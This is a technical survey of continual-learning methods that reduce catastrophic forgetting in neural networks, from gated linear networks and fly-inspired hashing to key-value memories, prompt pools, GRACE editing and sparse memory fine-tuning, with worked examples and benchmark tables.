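Suppose a neuron receives the predictions 0.8 and 0.6, and the selected weights are (0.5, 0.5). Their logits are 1.386 and 0.405, so the neuron predicts σ(0.896), or 0.71. If the correct answer is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weights rise to (0.540, 0.512), and the neuron would now predict 0.72 from the same inputs. If the table has 64 weight vectors, the other 63 stay the same.

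Each neuron has its own loss, so no error signal travels back through the network. The logit also cancels the σ of the layer below. For any one input, the whole network is therefore a chain of matrix multiplications:

$$p(x)=\sigma\big(W_L(x)\cdots W_2(x)\,W_1(x)\,\mathrm{logit}(q_0(x))\big)$$

The rows of each matrix are the weight vectors that x selects in that layer. If the matrices didn't depend on x, their product would be one fixed row of weights, and a deep network could compute no more than one neuron can.

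Splitting a neuron's weights into K vectors slows its learning, because each vector sees only some of the examples. Veness and colleagues put a limit on this cost. A neuron's regret is its total loss minus the loss it would have had with the best fixed weights for each address, chosen in hindsight. With a suitable learning rate, the regret after n examples satisfies

$$R_n\le\tfrac{3}{2}\,D\,G\sqrt{K\,n}$$

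where D is the largest distance between two allowed weight vectors and G is the largest possible gradient. Going from one vector to 64 multiplies the limit by eight, although it also makes the standard of comparison stricter. The limit grows more slowly than n, so the average regret per example falls towards zero.

The limit on regret applies to examples in any order, but it does not rule out forgetting, because regret counts each prediction only when the neuron makes it. A neuron that does well on task A and then on task B has low regret even if it has forgotten A by the end. The same paper proves that a large enough network learns any continuous function, but the proof assumes that the examples keep coming from the same source, an assumption that sequential training violates.

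### Random hyperplanes as a hash

With an ordinary hash function, changing one pixel of the input would give an unrelated address. A locality-sensitive hash is more likely to give two inputs the same address if they are similar. In *Gaussian Gated Linear Networks*, Budden, Marblestone and colleagues (2020) name one such method, SimHash, as the inspiration for how these networks choose addresses.

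The method cuts the space of possible inputs in two with a random hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and so on. An input gets a 1 if it lies on one side and a 0 otherwise. Several hyperplanes give a string of bits, called a signature, and each possible signature has its own weight vector. Six hyperplanes give 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible signatures.

Each hyperplane through the origin has a perpendicular direction v, and its bit is 1 if v · x is zero or positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are three hyperplanes, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8). For the input (2, 1), the dot products are 2, 1 and 0.4, so its signature is 111. For (1, 2), they are 1, 2 and −1, so its signature is 110. The two inputs select different weights because their signatures differ in the third bit.

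The chance that two inputs share a bit depends on the angle θ between them. In the plane that contains both inputs, a random hyperplane appears as a line through the origin at a random angle. It separates the inputs only if it passes between them, which happens with probability θ/π. They therefore share one bit with probability 1 − θ/π, and all m bits with probability

$$P(\text{same address})=\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^{m}$$

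| Angle between inputs | Same bit | Same six-bit address |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 94% | 71% |
| 20° | 89% | 49% |
| 45° | 75% | 18% |
| 60° | 67% | 8.8% |
| 90° | 50% | 1.6% |

Each neuron has its own six hyperplanes, so two inputs can share weights at some neurons but not others. Inputs 20 degrees apart share a weight vector at about half of the neurons, and inputs 90 degrees apart at about one in 64. Training on one input therefore affects similar inputs much more than dissimilar ones, as in CMAC.

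The actual networks don't quite follow this formula, because their hyperplanes don't pass through the origin. The bit is 1 if v · x is at least b, where v has length 1 and b is a random offset from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Two inputs now share a bit unless b falls between their dot products, so inputs share addresses more often. For two inputs with many components and the same mean square value s², the formula still works approximately if θ is replaced by a smaller angle θ′:

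$$\cos\theta'=\frac{s^2\cos\theta+1}{s^2+1}$$

If the inputs' mean square, s², is 1, inputs at right angles share a six-bit address 8.8% of the time instead of 1.6%. MNIST images with pixel values between 0 and 1 have a mean square of about 0.1, which would raise the sharing rate to roughly 40%. How well the hash separates inputs therefore depends heavily on how the designer scales them.

The addresses can also indicate how familiar an input is. In *Online Learning in Contextual Bandits using Gated Linear Networks*, Sezener, Hutter and colleagues (2020) counted how many times each weight vector had been updated. Their system chose actions and learned from the rewards. It favoured actions whose selected vectors had low counts, because it had learned least about those actions. It had the best average rank of ten algorithms on a standard set of problems.

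### The permuted-MNIST test

Veness, Lattimore and colleagues (2019), in *Gated Linear Networks*, tested forgetting on a sequence of eight permuted-MNIST tasks. They trained ten gated linear networks, one to recognise each digit. Each network had layers of 100, 25 and 1 neurons, and each neuron used six-bit addresses. The networks received no information about when a task ended or which task a test image came from.

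The team compared the gated networks with an ordinary network, with and without elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After one pass through each task's data, the gated networks were better than EWC at both learning new tasks and remembering old ones. EWC did better only with ten passes over each task. The gated networks beat the unprotected network by a wide margin in every test.

The comparison matched the number of neurons, with 1,260 on each side, but not the number of weights. The gated networks stored about 52 million weights, because each neuron had 64 vectors, while the ordinary network had about one million. EWC also stores old weights and their importance, but this accounts for only a small part of the difference. The gated networks used about 0.8 million weights for any one image, so the extra weights increased storage more than computation.

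These networks do not meet the conditions for the no-change guarantee. Even with hyperplanes through the origin, two images at right angles would share weights at about two of the 126 neurons in each network. A task has 60,000 training images, so some of them are bound to change weights that an old image uses. Any change in the lower layers also alters the inputs to the neurons above. Old outputs can therefore change, but the networks forget slowly because most updates have little effect on old images.

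### Why permuted MNIST favours input hashing

Veness and colleagues explain the result by saying that images from different tasks have very different signatures, so the network mostly uses different weights for each task. But the benchmark itself creates much of that difference.

Suppose each image has 100 white pixels and 684 black ones, and a 3 and an 8 have 50 white pixels in common. The cosine of the angle between them is 50/100, so they are 60 degrees apart. With hyperplanes through the origin, they share weights at 8.8% of neurons. If a random permutation reorders the 8's pixels, the two images will have about 100 × 100/784 ≈ 13 white pixels in common. The angle grows to 83 degrees, and they share weights at 2.5% of neurons. With the random offsets and pixel values of 0 and 1, the percentage of neurons at which they share weights falls proportionally less, from about 51% to 40%.

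In split MNIST, later tasks contain new digits drawn with the same strokes in the same places, so the hash has much less information for telling the tasks apart. A similar problem arises in most practical settings. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, give the example of a Mars rover that drives onto new terrain that looks confusingly like the old. Permuting the pixels, by contrast, is like randomly rewiring the rover's sensors. They call permuted MNIST an "unrealistic best case scenario".

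Their own explanation doesn't involve hashing. They trained a network on one task and measured the average entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, early in its training on the next. The entropy was 0.003 when the first task was the digits 0 to 4 and the second was 5 to 9, so the network gave almost all the probability for each new digit to one of the old ones. It was 0.453 when the second task was a permutation of the first. A confident wrong prediction produces a large error and a large change in the output weights, so the network overwrites less when its predictions are uncertain.

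This effect also helps EWC, because its penalty has more influence when the errors on the new task are small. Permuted MNIST therefore favors both EWC and the gated linear networks it is compared with. Farquhar and Gal found that EWC remembered only the latest task on class-incremental split MNIST. The permuted-MNIST result can't show whether a gated linear network would do better on that test. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) notes that permuted MNIST was already widely used despite such criticism.

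### The fruit-fly circuit

A circuit in the fruit fly's brain suggests another fixed hash, which researchers have tested in the harder class-incremental scenario. *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting With Associative Learning* (Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha, 2023) describes how flies learn which smells to avoid. About 50 types of neuron carry information about a smell to some 2,000 Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell adds up the signals from about six of the 50 types, chosen almost at random. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5% of Kenyon cells, leaving about 100.

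The active cells are the address. If two unrelated smells each activate a random 100 of the 2,000 cells, they share only about five. Similar smells share more, so this too is a locality-sensitive hash. When a smell comes with an electric shock, the fly weakens the connections from the active cells to an output neuron that triggers approach, and leaves all other connections unchanged.

The computer model has the same two stages. A fixed random matrix expands the input about 40 times, and only the most active units keep their values, which the model rescales to between 0 and 1. Let φ<sub>i</sub>(x) be the resulting activity of unit i, and w<sub>ij</sub> its connection to class j. For an example of class j, the model computes

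$$w_{ij}\leftarrow w_{ij}+\beta\,\varphi_i(x)$$

where β is the learning rate. It caps each weight at 1 and doesn't change the weights of any other class, which the researchers call partial freezing. To classify an input, the model adds up each class's weights from the active units, multiplied by their activity, and chooses the class with the highest total.

Ordinary training also lowers the scores of wrong classes, which is how new classes displace old ones. Suppose class A activates units 1 and 2, and class B activates units 2 and 3. Partial freezing gives A the weights (1, 1, 0) and B the weights (0, 1, 1). An example of A then scores 2 for A and 1 for B.

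A perceptron, an early kind of neural network, starts with the same weights for A. When it first receives an example of B, it wrongly classifies it as A, so it adds (0, 1, 1) to B's weights and subtracts it from A's, which become (1, 0, −1). An example of A now scores 1 for both classes, so the network can no longer classify it.

With partial freezing, the model ends up with the same weights whether it trains on the classes one after another or shuffled together, which is a stronger property than the experiments alone would suggest. This is because each class's weights are a capped sum over its own examples, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Accuracy on an old class can still fall, but only because there are more classes to confuse it with.

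Shen and colleagues tested the model on 20 classes, ten of digits and ten of clothing, split into ten tasks of two classes each. Every method started from the same preprocessed features. All used a network of the same size except brain-inspired replay, which generates imitations of old activity patterns. The last column shows the average drop in accuracy on a task from just after it was trained to the end of all ten tasks.

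| Method | Accuracy after ten classes | Average fall by the end |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19% | Nearly 100 points |
| EWC | 58% | 27 points |
| Gradient episodic memory | 69% | 24 points |
| Brain-inspired replay | 77% | 42 points |
| Fly model | 86% | 7 points |

After all 20 classes, the fly model's accuracy was 75%, 11 points below that of a network retrained on all the data. On CIFAR-100, split into 25 tasks of four classes each, it reached 41%, 13 points below retraining. Since the order of training makes no difference to the fly model, these gaps come from its simple learning rule and fixed code.

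Both the sparse code and the way the output weights were trained mattered. With the sparse code but ordinary training of the output weights, accuracy fell from 75% to 54% on the 20 classes and from 41% to 21% on CIFAR-100. The two versions that left all the hidden units active averaged only 7% on the 20 classes. However, the model doesn't learn features, so it needs something else, such as a network trained on other data, to turn each image into a useful list of numbers first.

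### Sparse distributed memory

The fly model resembles sparse distributed memory, which Pentti Kanerva proposed in 1988 as a model of how brains store memories. Each neuron has a random fixed address and a store of values. To write a pattern, the system finds every neuron whose address is close to the pattern's and adds the pattern's value to those neurons' stores. To read, it adds up the stores of the neurons whose addresses are closest to the query.

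For example, suppose the system writes pattern A to neurons 1 to 4 and pattern B to neurons 4 to 7. A query that activates neurons 2 to 5 reads A from three neurons and B from two, so the result is closer to A. Neuron 4 holds the sum of both patterns, which adds some noise.

Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* that the fly model is a version of sparse distributed memory. They argue that random addresses fit real data poorly, because real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Their network therefore learns its addresses. It has one hidden layer, in which only the ten neurons that respond most strongly to an input stay active.

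The network first trained on features of ImageNet photographs, so that its neurons spread out over the kinds of image that occur. Every neuron was active at the start of this training, and the number allowed to stay active gradually fell to ten. Without this step, many neurons would never win the competition to be active and would learn nothing, so fewer would be available for the later tasks. The network then learned CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each, with 2,000 passes over each task to encourage forgetting.

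The table gives final class-incremental accuracy with 10,000 hidden neurons. Memory aware synapses (MAS) is another method that penalises changes to important weights. The MNIST networks took pixels as input, and the others took features from a separate, frozen network.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, 50 tasks | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 65% | 16% | 67% |
| MAS | 67% | 40% | 58% |
| Sparse distributed memory | 71% | 43% | 53% |
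| Fly model | 82% | 58% | 91% |
| Sparse distributed memory with EWC | 86% | 51% | 86% |
| All data at once | 93% | 72% | 99% |

An unprotected network scored 21% on CIFAR-10. The fly model, which trained for only one pass, beat the learned addresses in all three columns. It needed many neurons to do so, and with 1,000 instead of 10,000, its accuracy was only 70% on CIFAR-10 and 36% on CIFAR-100. EWC protects individual weights within the active neurons, and adding it to the learned network closed the gap on CIFAR-10.

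EWC's 67% on MNIST is much higher than the 21% that van de Ven and colleagues measured on the same class-incremental problem. Bricken and colleagues found that when a network's predictions are almost certain, its gradients are close to zero, so EWC can't measure which weights are important. They made the predictions less confident while measuring importance, and tuned the strength of the penalty. With ten passes per task, these changes raised EWC's accuracy on split MNIST from about 20% to 63%.

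Limiting the number of active neurons was not enough by itself. A 1,000-neuron network with this limit but none of the other changes scored 29% on CIFAR-10, compared with 63% for the full design. Without normalised weights, a few neurons grew so strong that they were active for inputs from every task, and each new task overwrote them. A constant term in the output layer cut accuracy to 20% because it skewed predictions toward the latest classes.

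Training with Adam cut it to 23%. Adam divides each weight update by a running average of the size of recent gradients, which gets very small for a neuron that has been inactive for a long time. When the neuron becomes active again, the first updates to its weights are far too large.

Learned addresses also need stable features. When the team trained the image-processing layers together with the memory, many neurons stopped responding to any input, and the network no longer learned continually. They think this happened because the features kept moving away from the neurons' addresses. A fixed random hash doesn't leave addresses dead in this way, but it will also send an old image to a new address if the features change.

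The Active Dendrites method performs well on permuted MNIST with task labels, but it scored 20% on class-incremental split MNIST, about the same as an unprotected network. The second test has neither task labels nor permutations, so the result doesn't show which of the two the method had depended on.

### When the same input needs different answers

The fly model and sparse distributed memory can do well on new classes because different classes, such as cats and lorries, have different features. That difference is absent when two tasks use the same inputs. Suppose a system learns to determine whether a digit is even, and then whether it is less than 5. An image of a 3 selects the same weights in both tasks, but the correct answer is "no" in the first and "yes" in the second.

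The two questions have different answers for the digits 1, 3, 6 and 8. If all digits are equally common, a system that learns the second task perfectly will get only 60% right on the first. Any system that sees only the image must give the same answer for a given image in both tasks, so it can average at most 80% across them. Adding hyperplanes, enlarging the table or replaying old examples can't raise this limit.

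The address has to include something besides the input. *Globally Gated Deep Linear Networks* (2022) describes gates that depend on both the task and the input. A task signal first makes a random 75% of the gates available, with a different selection for each task. Each available gate then opens or closes according to which side of a random hyperplane the input is on. The network can therefore use different weights for the same image of a 3 in different tasks, while similar images within a task still share many weights. But the system again needs a task label or some way to infer the task.

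## How can a model learn which memory to use?

Grids and random hyperplanes give similar inputs similar addresses, but similarity in raw pixels or words is a poor guide to meaning. Two photographs of the same dog can have very different pixels, and two phrases with the same meaning can have different words. A network pretrained on a large collection of images or text often converts such pairs into similar lists of numbers. A system can use these lists, instead of the raw input, to find the right memory bucket.

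### Queries, keys and values

In a memory with learned keys, each bucket i has a key k<sub>i</sub> and a value v<sub>i</sub>. The key determines which inputs use the bucket, and the value holds the parameters they read. An encoder, usually a pretrained network, turns the input x into a query q. The system finds the keys closest to the query and ignores the rest. If I is the set of selected buckets, a common way to combine their values is

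$$m(x)=\sum_{i\in I}s_i\,v_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j\in I}e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

If two selected keys have dot products of 2 and 1 with the query, their values get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Other systems select a single key and return its value unchanged.

An ordinary linear layer is equivalent to a key-value memory that reads every entry for every input. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, start from this older result. Each step of gradient descent adds the product of an error signal v<sub>t</sub> and the layer's input x<sub>t</sub> to the weights, so after T steps the layer's output for a query q is

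$$W_Tq=W_0q+\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t\,(x_t\cdot q)$$

The training inputs are the keys and the error signals are the values. In the earlier two-weight network, training on task A stores a total of 0.5 under the key (1, 1), and training on task B stores −0.5 under the key (1, 0). A's input has a dot product of 2 with its own key and 1 with B's, so the output on A is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the network read only the closest key, it would leave out B's contribution and the output would stay at 1.

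Schlegel and colleagues replace the dot product with other measures of similarity, such as one that falls off quickly with distance. Their network has to store a new pair for every training example, so it keeps growing. A hybrid version adds a pair only when an input differs enough from earlier ones, and otherwise updates its existing parameters. The hybrid matched the growing network's performance at a small fraction of the size.

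### The discrete key-value bottleneck

Träuble, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*, place a memory with a fixed number of keys between a pretrained image encoder and the output. Their main version classifies an image in four steps:

1. The frozen encoder converts the image into a list of numbers.
2. Fixed random projections reduce this list to 256 short ones, each with 14 numbers.
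3. Each short list has its own table of 4,096 key-value pairs. The system finds the closest key in each table and reads its value, which contains ten numbers.
4. The system averages the 256 values and applies the softmax function to get a probability for each class.

Before the main training, the researchers set the keys using unlabelled images. They run the images through the encoder and move each key towards the average of the queries closest to it. They then freeze the keys and train only the values. Each image selects 256 of about a million key-value pairs, so training on it changes 2,560 of the 10.5 million numbers in the values.

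Träuble and colleagues tested the bottleneck on class-incremental CIFAR-10, with five tasks of two classes each and 2,000 passes over each task. It received no task labels and no signal when the task changed. Its final accuracy was 77.3% with the same frozen features that Bricken and colleagues used. Träuble and colleagues compare this with 71% for sparse distributed memory. But in Bricken and colleagues' tests, the fly model reached 82%, and sparse distributed memory combined with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reached 86%, so the bottleneck was not the best method for these features.

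The model's final accuracy was the same whether the classes arrived in sequence or shuffled together. The researchers attribute this partly to the frozen keys and partly to gradient descent without momentum. With both, each value receives roughly the same gradients over training in either order. With 256 or fewer pairs per table, accuracy differed between the two orders, probably because more classes had to share a key.

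*Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (2024) applies the method to text. It compares twelve designs and reports that the method improves results in most settings and performs comparably to dedicated continual-learning methods, provided that the keys start in suitable positions.

### Why the encoder is usually frozen

Changing the encoder can send an old input to a different bucket. Suppose an old image has a query of 0.4 and the two nearest keys are at 0 and 1, so the system reads the value stored at 0. If later training moves the query to 0.6, the system reads the value at 1, even though nothing has overwritten the value at 0. Training the keys can have the same effect. If the key at 1 moves to 0.7, it becomes the closest key to the original query of 0.4.

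Freezing the encoder and the keys prevents both problems, so the address function meets the first condition of the no-change guarantee. Träuble and colleagues add that fine-tuning an encoder can distort features it needs for unfamiliar data. Wu similarly recommends that language models with n-gram tables be updated by writing new knowledge only into the memory and leaving the backbone unchanged.

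However, a frozen encoder can't learn new distinctions. If it gives two species of bird nearly identical queries, they will use the same buckets, and training the values can't separate them. Träuble and colleagues' results depended heavily on the encoder. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.3% with CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, but 66.3% and 62.5% with two encoders trained only on unlabelled images. The researchers suggest occasionally retraining the encoder and keys on unlabelled data when queries start to fall far from every key, but they did not test this.

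### Prompt pools

A value can also be part of the input to a frozen model. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. A prompt is a short series of extra tokens, made of learned numbers, that the system places in front of the patches. The model's attention steps can use these tokens, so the prompt changes the model's output without changing its weights.

*Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces L2P, a method that stores a pool of such prompts, each with its own key. L2P runs the frozen model twice on each image. The first run uses the image alone, and its output becomes the query. L2P then selects the five of its ten keys that are closest to the query, places their prompts in front of the image patches and runs the model again. An output layer uses the second run's output to classify the image.

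Training changes the selected prompts, their keys and the output layer. It minimises

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_{i\in I}\gamma(q,k_i)$$

L<sub>class</sub> is the ordinary classification loss, and γ is the cosine distance between the query and a selected key. The second term pulls the selected keys towards the query, and λ sets the weight of that term.

The pool adds only 0.05% to the model's parameters. Each of its ten prompts has five tokens of 768 numbers, which makes 38,400 numbers in total, and the prompts' keys add another 7,680.

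The table below gives results on class-incremental split CIFAR-100. All the methods used the same pretrained model.

| Method | Accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Training only the output layer | 17.7% | 59.1 points |
| Training the whole model | 33.6% | 86.9 points |
| EWC | 47.0% | 33.3 points |
| Learning without forgetting | 60.7% | 27.8 points |
| Replay, 10 images per class | 67.9% | 33.3 points |
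| Replay, 50 images per class | 82.5% | 16.5 points |
| L2P, no stored images | 83.8% | 7.6 points |
| Training on all the data at once | 90.9% | – |

L2P stored no images but matched replay that stored 50 per class. Storing each task's knowledge in separate prompts can't explain all of this result, because the tasks largely used the same prompts. The frozen model alone doesn't explain it either, since training only its output layer on the tasks in sequence reached just 17.7% accuracy. Classifiers that use frozen features in other ways are an obvious alternative to L2P.

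Having separate prompts mattered more on a sequence of five dissimilar image datasets, where L2P reached 81.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 52.0% with a single prompt for everything, and to 58.3% when each key was the average of its prompt's tokens instead of being learned separately.

On these five datasets, L2P also discouraged each new task from using prompts that earlier tasks had used often. It multiplied a key's distance from the query by how often earlier tasks had selected that key. Without this step, accuracy fell to 62.3%. L2P needs no task label at test time, but its best result on dissimilar tasks required a signal marking the end of each task during training.

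L2P can also do well without that signal. On a version of CIFAR-100 where the mixture of classes shifted gradually, it reached 88.3% accuracy after seeing each batch of images once.

Because L2P keeps training its keys, an old image can later select different prompts. *CODA-Prompt* (2022) also notes that the classification loss has no direct effect on L2P's keys. The keys move to wherever the queries cluster, even if a different grouping would produce better answers. *CODA-Prompt* instead proposes building each prompt as a weighted sum of components.

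*Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) describes DualPrompt, a successor to L2P that keeps one set of prompts for knowledge shared by all tasks and another for knowledge specific to each task. *Key-Value Pair-Free Continual Learner via Task-Specific Prompt-Prototype* (2026) objects to key matching because prompts from every task compete for each image and the number of keys to search grows with the number of tasks.

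### GRACE: a key for each correction

A prompt pool has a fixed number of keys, but a system can also add keys as needed. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to correct a language model's mistakes one at a time. GRACE chooses one layer of the frozen model and uses the hidden state entering that layer as the query. Each key has a radius. If the query falls within the closest key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. Otherwise, the model runs as usual.

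When the model makes a mistake, GRACE measures the distance from the query to the closest key and compares it with the sum of that key's radius and a preset starting radius:

- If the distance is larger, or there are no keys yet, GRACE adds the query as a new key with the starting radius. It then trains a new value for 100 steps so that the model gives the correct answer.
- If the distance is no larger and the existing key gives the same answer as the correction, GRACE widens that key's radius.
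- If the distance is no larger but the answers differ, GRACE adds a new key and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

A correction therefore doesn't affect inputs outside every key's radius, and deleting a key removes its effect. But a later correction can undo an earlier one. Suppose the starting radius is 1 and hidden states are points on a line. A correction at 0 with the answer "yes" creates a key there. A second "yes" correction at 1.5 widens that key's radius to 2. A "no" correction at 2.5 then creates a second key and sets both radii to 1.25. The input at 1.5 is now within the radius of the "no" key only, so GRACE answers "no" there and the second correction is lost.

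In practice, such losses were small. The researchers corrected T5, a small question-answering model, 1,000 times in a row. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

| Method | Original test questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before any corrections | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuning on each mistake | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| The same, with regular retraining on past corrections | 0.27 | 0.99 |
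| GRACE | 0.69 | 0.96 |

GRACE stored the 1,000 corrections in 137 keys, because many of them had the same answer and similar hidden states. When the researchers replaced false sentences in generated biographies, almost every correction was unique, and 1,392 corrections required 1,341 keys.

A larger starting radius makes a correction apply to more rephrasings of a question, but also to more unrelated inputs. Corrections don't spread to related facts. If GRACE changes a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, it won't update the answer about the second-latest pandemic. With about 4,500 keys, the edited T5 model took 1.32 times as long to run as the original.

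### Searching a million keys

Comparing a query with a few thousand keys takes little compute, but a language model may need to search millions of keys for every token. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) makes this practical by building each key from two halves. It uses two lists of 1,024 half-keys, and every combination of one half-key from each list is the key to a separate slot, which gives 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 slots.

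The search also splits the query in two and compares each half with the half-keys in one list. A slot's score is the sum of its two half-keys' scores. Suppose the top three scores are 5, 3 and 1 in the first list and 4, 3 and 0 in the second. To find the best two slots, the system keeps the top two half-keys from each list and adds their scores in all four combinations. The sums are 9, 8, 7 and 6, so the best two slots are the ones that score 9 and 8.

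This shortcut always finds the same slots as a full search. To find the best k slots, the system keeps the top k half-keys from each list. A slot that uses a lower-ranked half-key can't be among the best k, because replacing that half-key with each of the k better ones gives k slots that score higher.

A full search compares the query with 1,048,576 keys. The shortcut makes 2,048 half-length comparisons, which take as much work as 1,024 full ones, or about a thousandth of the full search. Finding the best 32 slots then requires 32 × 32 = 1,024 additions.

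Other fast search methods build an approximate index of the keys. Earlier memory networks had to rebuild this index regularly as training changed the keys, while product keys need no separate index. But each half-key belongs to 1,024 slots, so changing a half-key alters the scores of all 1,024. This is another reason to freeze the keys before adding new knowledge.

Lample and colleagues used product keys to give language models more capacity with little extra computation, rather than to prevent forgetting. They replaced the feed-forward step in one layer of a 12-layer transformer with a memory of 262,144 slots. This model predicted news text better than a 24-layer model without a memory and ran twice as fast.

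Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, found that memory layers helped most on factual questions. For a model with 373 million ordinary parameters, adding a million memory slots raised the F1 score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 17.7 to 28.1 with almost no extra computation. Their largest memory had 64 million slots and 128 billion parameters. However, performance fell when memory replaced the feed-forward step in more than three layers.

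*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) goes further by updating the keys and values as the model reads, after each chunk of text. Because the keys change, it needs an additional loss to stop the queries from concentrating on a few slots.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

In October 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether a memory layer could learn new facts without losing old knowledge. Their model had 1.3 billion parameters and 22 layers. Before pretraining, they replaced the feed-forward step in layer 12 with a memory of a million slots. The model read 128 slots for each token, 32 for each of four queries.

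The memory's keys and the layers before the memory stay frozen during fine-tuning, so the model always selects the same slots for an old text. Yet training every slot that the model read for the new text still caused forgetting, probably because the model needs some of the same general-purpose slots for old texts. Training on a new fact about a swimmer, for example, might change slots that the model also uses for unrelated questions.

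Their solution borrows TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words that are common in one document but rare elsewhere. They first recorded which slots the model used on 1,000 batches of ordinary web text. For each new batch, they give slot i the score

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{N+1}{n(i)+1}$$

Here c(i) is the number of times the new batch reads slot i, N is the number of background batches, and n(i) is the number of those batches that used slot i. The model still reads all its usual slots, but training changes only the highest-scoring ones.

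For example, suppose a new batch makes 10,000 reads. One slot accounts for 100 of them but also appeared in 999 of the 1,000 background batches, so its score is 0.01 × log(1,001/1,000), or about 0.00001. Another slot accounts for 20 reads but appeared in nine background batches, so its score is 0.002 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.009. Training is therefore much more likely to change the second slot.

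In the main test, the model learned 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one at a time, using 64 paraphrases of each, and changed at most 500 slots per step. The researchers then measured the fall in its F1 score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions:

| Method | Fall on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

All three methods learned the new facts roughly equally well. In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 passages from Wikipedia articles. Sparse memory fine-tuning again matched the other methods on the new material and forgot much less.

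The choice of slots explains part of this advantage. When training changed the 500 slots that the model read most often on the new batch, without considering the background text, the model learned about as much but forgot more. The difference grew when training could change only 50 slots. The researchers also looked for slots that the model used both for every paraphrase of a fact and for the question about it. They typically found 100 to 500 per fact, and for some facts, changing 25 slots was enough to teach the model the answer.

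The comparison is not perfectly even because the memory model used plain gradient descent and the two baselines used AdamW. But sparse memory fine-tuning also forgot less when every method used AdamW, so the difference in optimizers doesn't explain the result. With plain gradient descent, the baselines learned less. The best full fine-tuning run scored 0.65 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the memory model, and that run's NaturalQuestions score fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

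The scoring rule protects slots that many background texts use, but it can leave a slot that stores one rare fact open to change, because that slot may appear in none of the background batches. Lin and colleagues suggest giving more weight to any slot that old questions use even once. They tested the method only on factual knowledge, which a model can already get by looking up documents. It has not been tested on skills such as coding.

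### Fitting memory layers to existing models

Lin and colleagues' model had its memory layer from the start, but most language models don't have one. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (April 2026), Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues added memory layers to a model that had already been trained, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion parameters. They replaced the feed-forward steps in three layers with new memories. This damaged the model, so they trained the memories on general conversations to restore its abilities. They then fine-tuned selected slots on new questions.

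They also tried a different scoring rule, based on KL divergence:

$$\text{score}(i)=p_{\text{new}}(i)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(i)}{p_{\text{background}}(i)}$$

Here p<sub>new</sub>(i) is slot i's share of the reads in the new batch, and p<sub>background</sub>(i) is its share of background use. Neither rule was consistently better. TF-IDF preserved old knowledge better when the model learned trivia questions, and the KL rule helped when the model learned a different set of factual questions.

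Sparse memory fine-tuning learned within a few hundred steps, while full fine-tuning learned less and got worse at mathematics. But this evidence is weak because the paper presents its results only as graphs, doesn't test LoRA and describes its set-up inconsistently. For instance, it gives the size of the recovery dataset as 20,000 examples in one place and 10,000 in another.

The same four researchers ran a more careful test in May, reported in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They trained the same Qwen model on 60,000 medical exam questions, each with four possible answers. They gave each of three layers a memory of 16,384 slots and changed at most 512 slots per layer at each training step. In one version the memory replaced the feed-forward step, and in the other the layer kept that step and added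 the memory's output to its result.

The researchers measured forgetting with trivia questions and with perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Method | Medical questions | Trivia questions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
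| Replacement memory, KL rule | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| Added memory, KL rule | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Added memory, TF-IDF rule | 34.6% | 25.5% | 12.8 |

With the KL rule, replacing the feed-forward steps caused more forgetting than LoRA on both measures and produced a much smaller gain. Adding the memory instead preserved the model's earlier abilities, but the gain on medical questions was 2.5 points with the KL rule, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. With Lin and colleagues' TF-IDF rule, the gain was 0.2 points, rising to 2.5 when the model also learned how strongly to weight each memory.

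These results are less favourable than Lin and colleagues' finding that sparse memory learned as much as the alternatives. Gupta and colleagues used much smaller memories and gave the model little time to learn to use them. The test set had only 1,000 medical questions, so a gain of 2.5 points means about 25 more correct answers. They also report only one setting for LoRA. It might have forgotten much less with a lower learning rate that limited its gain to the same 2.5 points.

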